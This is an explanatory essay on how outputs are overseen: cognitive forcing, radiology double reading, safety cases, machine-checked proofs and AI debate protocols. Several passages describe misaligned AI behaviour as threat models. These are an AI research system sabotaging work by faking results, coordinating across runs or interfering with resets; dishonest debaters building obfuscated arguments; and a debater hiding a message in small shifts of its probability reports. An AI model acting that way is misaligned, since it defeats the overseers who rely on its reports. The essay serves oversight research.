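Results since 2021 have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Another approach is to withhold part of the AI's explanation so that the reader has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This counts against the view that mental effort is valuable in itself, since the readers who had to work out the rest of the explanation did worse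 than those who were given all of it. The full explanations probably made the suggestions easy to check, and explanations tend to reduce overreliance when they do that.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on a task closer to office work. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the accompanying draft, and three of the five drafts contained planted errors. Some participants first had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

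People who had examined the assumptions accepted flawed drafts significantly less often than people who had answered the what-if questions. Neither group differed significantly from people who had done no exercise, and doing both exercises was no better. The paper's regression, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the assumptions group as the least accurate, although the raw figures rank it as the most accurate. The regression also shows people doing better on drafts with planted errors, while the raw figures show them doing worse, so its coding of right and wrong answers may be reversed. The study is decent evidence that examining assumptions works better than answering what-if questions, but poor evidence that either exercise improves on a plain review.

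The difference between the two exercises fits the idea that a reviewer's effort has to reveal something about the plan. A language model wrote the assumption questions for each plan, so a careful reader might notice that the plan assumed something the task contradicted. The what-if questions came from a template, and imagining a different plan doesn't reveal much about whether this one is right. Ghosh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two exercises differed in other ways. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so reviewers' opinions seem to be a poor guide to which approval steps work.

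The 30-second wait in the original experiment is harder to explain, because a delay contains no information about a meal, yet it did not do significantly worse than making people answer first. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form their own answer while they wait and then compare it with the AI's. If so, the information comes from their own judgment, and the delay gives them time to form it. This would work for photographs of food, which people can think about without help, but would do little for a reviewer who waits 30 seconds without opening the code change. The experiment was also too small to rank the three designs, so waiting may be the weakest.

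Requiring a written reason for approval raises the same issue. A reviewer can write "Looks fine" about any change, so a form that allows this answer doesn't help separate good changes from bad ones. If reviewers must instead name the test they ran and give its output, the form is harder to fill in for a change that fails the test. The formula predicts that the second form will work better, but none of these experiments compared the two.

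### Radiologists and the second signature

Much of the best evidence on how professionals respond to wrong AI advice comes from radiology. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, however, wrong suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists.

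These experiments measured the bias that a forcing step would have to overcome, but did not test such a step. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* warns that direct evidence on many of the biases in breast imaging is still limited, and that researchers often extrapolate from other fields.

A rule that reviewers must form their own opinion first also fails if the queue already shows them the AI's opinion. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the list of waiting examinations showed which ones the AI had classified as normal. Some radiologists read all of those one after another in the AI-supported software, then switched to different software for the rest. They did this partly because colleagues could compare notes more easily when everyone had used the same program.

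Another way to make approval harder is to require two people to agree. This is routine in breast screening, where two readers often examine each mammogram and a further reader or a panel settles disagreements. How much the second person helps depends on how independent the two are. Suppose one reviewer at the payments company approves 30% of faulty changes, so that 1.5 of the five faulty changes each day go out. A second reviewer who independently misses 30% would reduce that to 0.45. If the second reviewer signs without looking half the time, about one faulty change still goes out each day. If both reviewers miss the same faults, the second review takes time but catches no additional faults.

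The second reader's independence seems to depend on who read first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared readings started by an AI with readings started by a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. People may defer to a colleague more than to a machine, which would be a reason to hide the first reviewer's decision from the second. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI first (80.8%) than with a human first (85.0%), and the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

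Someone also has to settle disagreements. The same paper describes a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI replaced the second radiologist. Cancer detection held steady with half as many human readings, but 38% more cases went to arbitration. At the payments company, similar disagreements would go to the senior engineer, whose queue was already nearly full. People can also start giving the second signature out of habit, as happens when users approve coding agents' permission prompts.

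### Safety cases

When the reviewer does the extra work, the workload grows with every output and the reviewer gains nothing from a release. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation put much of the work on the organisation that wants approval, rather than requiring the regulator to prove that a system is dangerous. The organisation has to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

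A safety case starts with a general claim, such as "this system will not cause unacceptable harm here", and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. It also lists *defeaters*, specific doubts that would undermine the argument if they were true, and the developer has to answer each one. Each defeater identifies the claim or piece of evidence it challenges, so the developer can't respond with general reassurance.

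Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote one for an imagined AI system that does research inside an AI company. The developer trains it by having AI systems argue against each other before a judge, with the aim of making it honest. Copies of the system then work in a data centre with no outside connection. Each run lasts perhaps 12 hours and produces a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The worry is that the system might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. One step of the argument goes like this:

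- Claim: to sabotage the research effectively, the system would have to take at least a certain number of bad actions, called Z.
- Evidence: an analysis of how the system might attack, given that the company uses a paper only if a separately trained checker finds it true in every one of several debates.
- Defeater: the system could sabotage the work slowly, over many papers, with statements that are misleading but not technically false. The checker would not catch these.
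- Reply: resetting the data centre after each run makes it harder for runs to coordinate, and the company could add measures against suspicious correlations between papers.

The reply reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Elsewhere, the sketch raises the possibility that the system could interfere with the reset, or that separate runs, being copies of the same model, could coordinate without communicating. It also notes that the system keeps learning during use, so it might find ways to do damage with fewer than Z bad actions. The sketch gives no specific reply to this last concern.

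The next claim is that the system can't take Z bad actions in a single run, because debate training keeps its error rate low. The evidence would be a calculation. Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and Z is 10. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is roughly one in nine million. But a system that made no errors in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same average error rate, and it could sabotage a tenth of its papers. A sceptical reader can see that the calculation depends on errors being independent and ask for evidence that they don't cluster.

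Buhl and colleagues concede that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They leave some evidence boxes in their diagram blank, including the one for their assumption about how training is most likely to fail, which they call mostly a hunch. An approver who saw only a confident summary might never learn that this evidence was missing.

The blank boxes also suggest a way to judge safety cases. If a developer could write an equally convincing case for an unsafe system, b is close to g and the case is weak evidence that the system is safe. Defeaters help when at least one of them would be hard to answer honestly if the system were unsafe. Finding those defeaters requires someone with an incentive to look for them, but a developer writing its own case has an incentive to look for favourable evidence.

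*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a related criticism of AI safety cases. In established safety engineering, teams use the safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. AI safety cases have mostly been written to justify a finished system at deployment. A serious flaw found that late is expensive to act on, so the team has more reason to explain it away.

According to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind has committed to safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. A regulator who receives one faces a similar problem to the payments company's reviewers, because a long argument full of expert judgment may take almost as much work to check as it took to write.

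### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof about a program can be very hard to find but easy to check. The person writing the proof states a property of the program in a formal language, then proves it in steps small enough for another program, the proof checker, to verify. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because if a model hallucinates nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small amount of code, so people can examine it closely.

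In the formula, b is almost zero for the property the author stated, because a false statement passes only if the checker or its assumptions are faulty. The share of good programs that pass, g, may be well below one, since a program can have the property without anyone managing to prove it. A company that released only proven code would avoid many false acceptances but would also make many false rejections.

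Until recently such proofs were impractical because they took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They began with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to look for crashes. A fuzz test that finds nothing shows only that the inputs it tried were harmless. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests' expected outcomes into properties covering every input up to a size limit, and Claude wrote the proofs.

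EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the small test programs through which a fuzzer exercises a library. The proofs guarantee that, for any input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks, and the proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A Russian account, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or some 33 lines of proof per instruction. No human reviewer could read that much, but none needs to, because the checker in Rocq, the proof system used, verifies the proofs.

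Trying to write a proof can reveal bugs even when the attempt fails. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, report similar results for the program that runs most Python code. AI agents translated its functions into Lean, another proof language, tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and proved theorems about it. The project accepted a function only after a second agent, which hadn't written it, agreed that the work was correct. It has accepted 4,071 functions this way and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Writing a proof requires stating what a function does in every unusual case, which is often where the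 bugs were.

These projects also show that an endorsement's value doesn't have to depend on the effort behind it. A proof supports the same conclusion whether it took an expert five years or Claude an afternoon. The value of a written justification may depend on effort, because the work of writing one used to screen out careless applicants. If a model can produce a persuasive safety argument in seconds, whether or not the system is safe, that screening is lost and nothing replaces it. Approval steps that require evidence such as proofs can therefore remain useful when AI makes the work easy, but steps that require only paperwork probably can't.

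### What a proof leaves open

The guarantee for the 123 libraries applies to a model of a computer in which each program runs on a RISC-V processor, in a single thread, as one self-contained file with a fixed amount of memory. Most software runs under messier conditions, and OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code while the program runs) and misbehaving hardware among the risks that remain. Other entry points into the same libraries may also have bugs. Where Claude had to patch a library before proving it safe, the proof does not cover unpatched copies already in use.

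Some of these gaps are closing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86, a processor design much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model.

Every proof also relies on components that it doesn't cover. For a project that verified part of a system called SP1, the Ethereum Foundation lists what readers still have to trust, including the tools that translate the code into Lean, the axioms and the theorem statements. Anyone who runs verified Lean code also has to trust Lean's runtime, the software that executes it. *who watches the watchers* describes a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents had built and proved correct in Lean. Fuzzing this version revealed a buffer overflow in the runtime, which the proof didn't cover.

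The largest gap is between the property someone proved and the property people need. A payment program proved never to crash can still send money to the wrong account. A proof that a program follows a written standard is more useful. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to its published specification, but most business software has no such specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make.

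In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They ran it on 164 short programming problems, ten times each, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the results. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, a statement of what the program's output must satisfy. For these, the verifier had confirmed properties such as that the program would finish, but not that it gave the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition tied to a separately written specification. The remaining 3.4% had some other postcondition, which might still be meaningful. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting "verified" as a single number, rather than the earlier system, whose prompt never asked for postconditions.

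The paper's own system accepts only programs whose postconditions refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. Some of these failures could come from the tests or the translation into another language, but a specification that doesn't capture the task is an obvious possible cause. The paper illustrates this with a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the answer be zero or more, so the proof is valid even though the program returns 0 when given 5, 3 and 7.

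This weakness is much easier to expose than to avoid. A technique called Post2Exe turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on answers known to be wrong. If the postcondition accepts one of them, it is too weak. A reviewer at the payments company could do the same without reading the proof, by thinking of a payment that should never go through and checking whether the stated property rules it out.

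## Debate in theory: when a false claim is cheaper to attack than to defend

In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human decides which one won. One bad example is enough to expose a weak specification, and debate is meant to give challengers the same advantage when no proof checker can settle a claim. Debate is a form of *scalable oversight*, which covers methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems.

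### Following one line of argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI through debate. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, whose verdict determines their rewards, and whatever one gains the other loses. Papers on debate often use the name Alice for the system that defends an answer and Bob for its challenger.

Suppose Alice says that a change to the payments program can never charge a customer twice. Bob replies that the function for retrying failed payments can. Alice says this function looks for an existing payment before it charges anyone. Bob says it looks in a copy of the database that may be several seconds out of date. The engineer judging the debate now only has to find out which database the function reads.

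A complete justification of the change would cover every function, but the debate covers only one branch of it, because Bob chooses what to contest and Alice has to defend that part. Bob wins if he refutes any one part of Alice's case, even if the rest is sound. If Bob is good at finding weak points and Alice's claim survives at the weakest one, the judge has some evidence that the parts nobody discussed are sound too.

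All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

Their mathematical example is counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to split the range in half and give counts for the two halves that add up to seven, so at least one count is wrong. Perhaps she correctly says there are four primes below 8, but says there are three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that. After four rounds she is defending a claim about a single number, such as "9 is prime", and the judge checks only that claim. A range of about a million numbers would take 20 rounds.

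With perfect players, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. A judge who can only check a proposed solution is limited to NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

The weak point of this result is how much computing Bob needs. To say which half of the range has the wrong count, he has to know the right counts, which is an enormous computation for large ranges. The theorem gives both players unlimited computing power. Debate makes a challenge easy for the judge to settle, but Bob may still need a lot of computing to find the error.

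### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on a series of debates between people. They had fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to cheat, such as being evasive or using ambiguous words, but the debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can split the claim into two statements, that the number has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these statements is false. But an honest debater who could identify the false one in every round could factor the number,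 and cryptographers chose numbers like this because they are so hard to factor.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust that particular argument because it looks so different from the honest one. They were more worried about debates on physics problems, where dishonest debaters could build obfuscated arguments for every question the project had studied. The debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim is true and supports their answer, then repeat this with further sub-claims. If the answer is wrong, they soon have a collection of plausible false assumptions, which is enough to defend almost anything.

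The honest debater can see that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being flawed. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument, so the objection doesn't help the judge tell whether an argument is sound. Checking steps at random doesn't help much either, because if one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 50 of them has a 5% chance of finding it.

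Expertise doesn't necessarily solve the problem. An expert may know the answer from seeing many similar cases, but an argument that a layperson could check is much longer and structured differently, so the expert's intuitions don't reveal which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Researchers have tried both approaches in later protocols.

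### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one debater, Alice, writes out all her work in steps small enough for a human to judge. The other debater, Bob, searches her work and points to one step that he says is wrong, and the human judges that step. An honest debater needs little more computing than it takes to do the task once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task.

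After training, the two models can debate without a human. The default is then to release Alice's output for people to rely on, unless Bob points to a flaw.

Human judgements vary, and the protocol allows for that. In the paper's example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study because its methods are flawed. She must also estimate how likely a human is to agree that they are flawed, perhaps 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

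Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long task. The theorem therefore requires that changing each judgement's probability by at most δ changes the final answer's probability by less than K × δ. The number of human judgements grows with K². Even when K is 1, settling one dispute takes about 20 million samples with the constants printed in the protocol, whereas one judgement would be enough if human answers never varied.

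Debate can also require too much work from Alice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the paper, points out that a model may have learned shortcuts, and that the same work may be too long to write out in steps a human can judge. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps that only an AI can judge, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a human can judge. The full transcript would have a million steps. Alice could instead write the short version, let Bob pick a step, and expand only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if neither knows which of the original 1,000 steps is wrong, Bob can't make a useful choice, and the obfuscated argument works again.

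### Letting the challenger merely doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. She earns an amount proportional to his error if she is right about the direction and loses that amount if she is wrong. In the last round, a human verdict replaces Bob's estimates.

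Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on ten sub-claims, one of which is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Bob can consistently maintain that one of the ten is false and that the conclusion therefore fails. He wins without identifying the false sub-claim, because Alice can't show that any of his estimates is too low.

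For software, this means Bob can say where bugs are likely without having to find one. Alice then has to supply enough tests that the code still looks correct when Bob has some doubt about each test.

The method also rejects some honest arguments. If a true conclusion depends on every one of many sub-claims, a little doubt about each is enough for the argument to lose. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that when each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false rejections because their protocol can't distinguish an unstable argument that is true from one that is false.

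The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so she might still get away with a false answer to a particular one. Bob's winning strategy also depends on hers. The proof's upper bound on the computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. For ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and co-authored the July 2026 revision. A mathematical proof is a good example of a fragile argument, since one bad step can ruin it and experts may take a long time to notice.

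### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol that handles the same class of problems. In Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, each round goes like this:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed in advance on a rule for combining the answers, such as a majority vote. If her answers don't give the result she claimed, she loses.
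2. Bob checks how fragile the argument is. If it is more fragile than an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion. The next round is about that sub-claim.

After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the one sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

Suppose the original claim is that most of the 99 published papers on a topic support a certain statistical assumption, and Alice says that two thirds of them, or 66, do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Without knowing anything about the individual papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1/4, of catching a lie.

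If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, being wrong about just one of them would overturn the majority. Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding that paper by checking one at random, and he would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too fragile, and he wins without checking any.

Li and colleagues measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and any set of sub-claims whose answers would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total for all the sub-claims is ρ. When Alice claims 66 papers, at least 17 of those answers must be reversed to change the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. When she claims 50, each needs a weight of 1 and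 ρ is 50.

Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

That wrong answer becomes the claim for the next round, where the same reasoning applies. In a debate of d rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least ρ^(−d). The table shows how this lower bound changes with the number of papers Alice says support her, if the arguments in all three rounds are equally fragile.

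| Papers claimed, out of 99 | ρ | Minimum chance of a catch, one round | Minimum chance of a catch, three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66 | 3.9 | 26% | 1 in 59 |
| 60 | 5.5 | 18% | 1 in 162 |
| 55 | 9.2 | 11% | 1 in 770 |
| 50 | 50 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |

With ρ at 4 and three rounds, the chance is at least 1 in 64. Running the debate about 190 times raises it to 95% and takes about 190 human judgements, one per run. Splitting every claim into 99 sub-claims three times over would produce about 970,000 leaves, or final sub-claims.

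The agreed limit on ρ determines which honest arguments fail. With a limit of 4, Alice loses if exactly 60 papers support her claim, even though the claim is true. With a limit of 6, she would win, but it would then take about 650 runs to be 95% sure of catching a false claim in a three-round debate. As with the release threshold, the right limit depends on how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection.

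This protocol fixes two weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee covers each individual question, and honesty is a *dominant strategy*, the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but the paper is purely theoretical. A dishonest Alice may still have a 63 in 64 chance of going uncaught in a single three-round run with ρ at 4. She has a strong reason to be honest only if there are many runs and being caught once is enough to lose.

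The paper also proves a matching lower bound. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that reaches the right verdict with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d answers about human judgement. For 95% reliability with ρ at 4 and three rounds, that is 58 answers, so no method could reduce the protocol's 190 by much more than a factor of three. A method that asks fewer questions will probably miss some set of leaves that would change the conclusion if their answers were reversed, so it would usually give the same verdict before and after the reversal.

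The bound also counts questions that Bob answers himself by predicting what a human would say. It is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the human may answer only one question but Bob has to read the entire transcript.

When a conclusion needs every sub-claim to be true, ρ equals the number of sub-claims. Mathematical proofs and many claims about software are like this. For example, "This program never charges anyone twice" is false if even one path through the code charges someone twice. The prover-estimator paper suggests that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and save debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For the payments company, debate would be better suited to judging whether customers are likely to misunderstand a new screen than to judging whether the code is free of faults.

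### How little the judge has to read

Human time is often the scarcest resource in oversight. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues introduced *debate query complexity* in *Debate is efficient with your time*. It is the smallest total number of bits a judge must read from the debate transcript and the original question to be sure of reaching the right verdict.

Their method works on any computation that can be written as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, the output Alice gave for that gate, and the gate's two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits in total. A circuit with about a million gates needs 23 bits, and doubling its size adds one more.

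The paper proves that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits.

These results assume all-powerful debaters, so Bob always finds the faulty gate and obfuscated arguments never arise. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, since checking a logic gate takes a moment while deciding whether a study's methods are sound may take a day. Still, the theorem suggests that finding the flaw and judging it are bigger obstacles than the length of the transcript.

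### True statements with a hidden purpose

A debate can end in the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but she also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can choose evidence that supports the verdict and also hints at poor maintenance. The debate question doesn't cover maintenance, and her opponent, Bob, has no false statement to attack.

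Holland and colleagues analyse a version of this problem in doubly-efficient debate. Alice must report a probability at each step, and the protocol tolerates small errors because estimates from samples are never exact. She can therefore encode a hidden message by shifting all her reports slightly up or down, with almost no effect on her chance of winning. Each shift carries very little information, but the total grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift.

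The leak is slow under the protocol's own strict settings. When K is 1, the theorem covers shifts of up to 1/2,400, and at that size it would take millions of steps to reveal much. But those settings require 20 million samples to resolve a dispute, so a practical protocol would have to tolerate larger errors. If Alice could shift her reports by five percentage points, a few hundred steps might be enough, by the same scaling.

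Their partial remedy is to let Bob also object that Alice's recent reports all lean the same way, even if each one is within the tolerance. A steady lean becomes detectable over many steps because random errors tend to cancel out. Catching a shift of 1/2,400 would take a window of about 256 steps. The judge has to do more checking, and the method catches only a persistent lean in the reported probabilities. It wouldn't stop Alice from choosing which true facts about the bridge to mention.

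### What the theorems assume about human judgement

The later protocols treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. Its answer about a step counts as the truth. In the versions with varying answers, the truth is the probability that a human would say yes. The debaters can also consult the oracle, and this access represents their ability to predict human answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that this may overestimate how accurately AI systems can predict those answers, and they leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

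Even rare mistakes matter when a protocol relies on many runs. Suppose the human wrongly rejects a true sub-claim 1% of the time, and Alice loses if a sub-claim is rejected in any of 190 runs. An honest Alice would then have only about a 15% chance of passing all 190. If three people voted on each sub-claim and made their mistakes independently, her chance would rise to about 94%, but this would require three times as many human judgements.

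Voting doesn't correct mistakes that most people share. Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If the judges all hold the same false belief, a dishonest Alice can steer the debate towards a sub-claim that depends on it, and the oracle will rule in her favour every time.

The lower bound of Li and colleagues also depends on the black-box assumption. Some classical results on checking computations do much better by using details of how the judge's decision procedure works. Li and colleagues doubt this could be done for people, because it would essentially mean reading the code behind human judgement. They leave open whether relaxing the assumption only partly would help.

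The theorems also assume that a judge can rule on a small piece of an argument without understanding the rest. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. The debate narrows to whether one statement about "forgetful functors" follows from three others. A judge who has never heard of a forgetful functor might still check the logic correctly, or might miss a flaw hidden in the unfamiliar words. They considered it an empirical question whether people judge well enough for debate to work.

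## Debate and AI critics in experiments

Experiments on debate use people or weaker models as judges and check their verdicts against known answers. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent. If debate works, judges should be more accurate when a second AI can object.

In some early experiments, judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read, while the debaters could quote from it. Debate did better than consultancy, and the judges' mistakes suggest why. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), 52% of the mistakes in consultancy involved a judge who failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. But in a quarter of the mistakes in debate, the judge had ended it after one round. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*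 (2024) traces most wrong verdicts in debate to the debater with the right answer, who often chose poor quotes.

These experiments partly measured how well debate reveals text hidden from the judge. The engineer at the payments company can read a whole code change but needs help seeing what is wrong with it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included tasks like this, such as maths and coding, where debate's gains over consultancy were smaller. When the stronger model chose which answer to defend, adding an opponent made weak judges better at rejecting its wrong answers but worse at accepting its right ones.

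### Bugs found and bugs invented

An AI critic is a simpler way to challenge an output, because it only has to point out problems. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic at OpenAI called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, spending about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

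It also invented more bugs. Models that reported more imaginary bugs tended to catch more real ones, since a critique that makes more claims has more chances to find a real one. McAleese and colleagues adjusted this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing among them using a quality score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which missed fewer bugs but invented more. The researchers didn't know which setting was best for training ChatGPT.

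Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique, and could delete or edit its comments, wrote reviews that were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer invented problems. Their reviews still contained more invented problems than those of contractors working alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and the reviewers had read its objections. About three in four of its challenges did not substantially lower the rating.

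### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a critic improves the verdicts of a weaker model that can see everything. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy of it, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, so it doesn't have to attack a solution that it thinks is correct. Both then argue for two rounds, and the weaker model decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer argues alone.

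The experiments used 976 programming problems, 120 logic puzzles and five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows how adding the critic changed the score and how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself.

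| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score, points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
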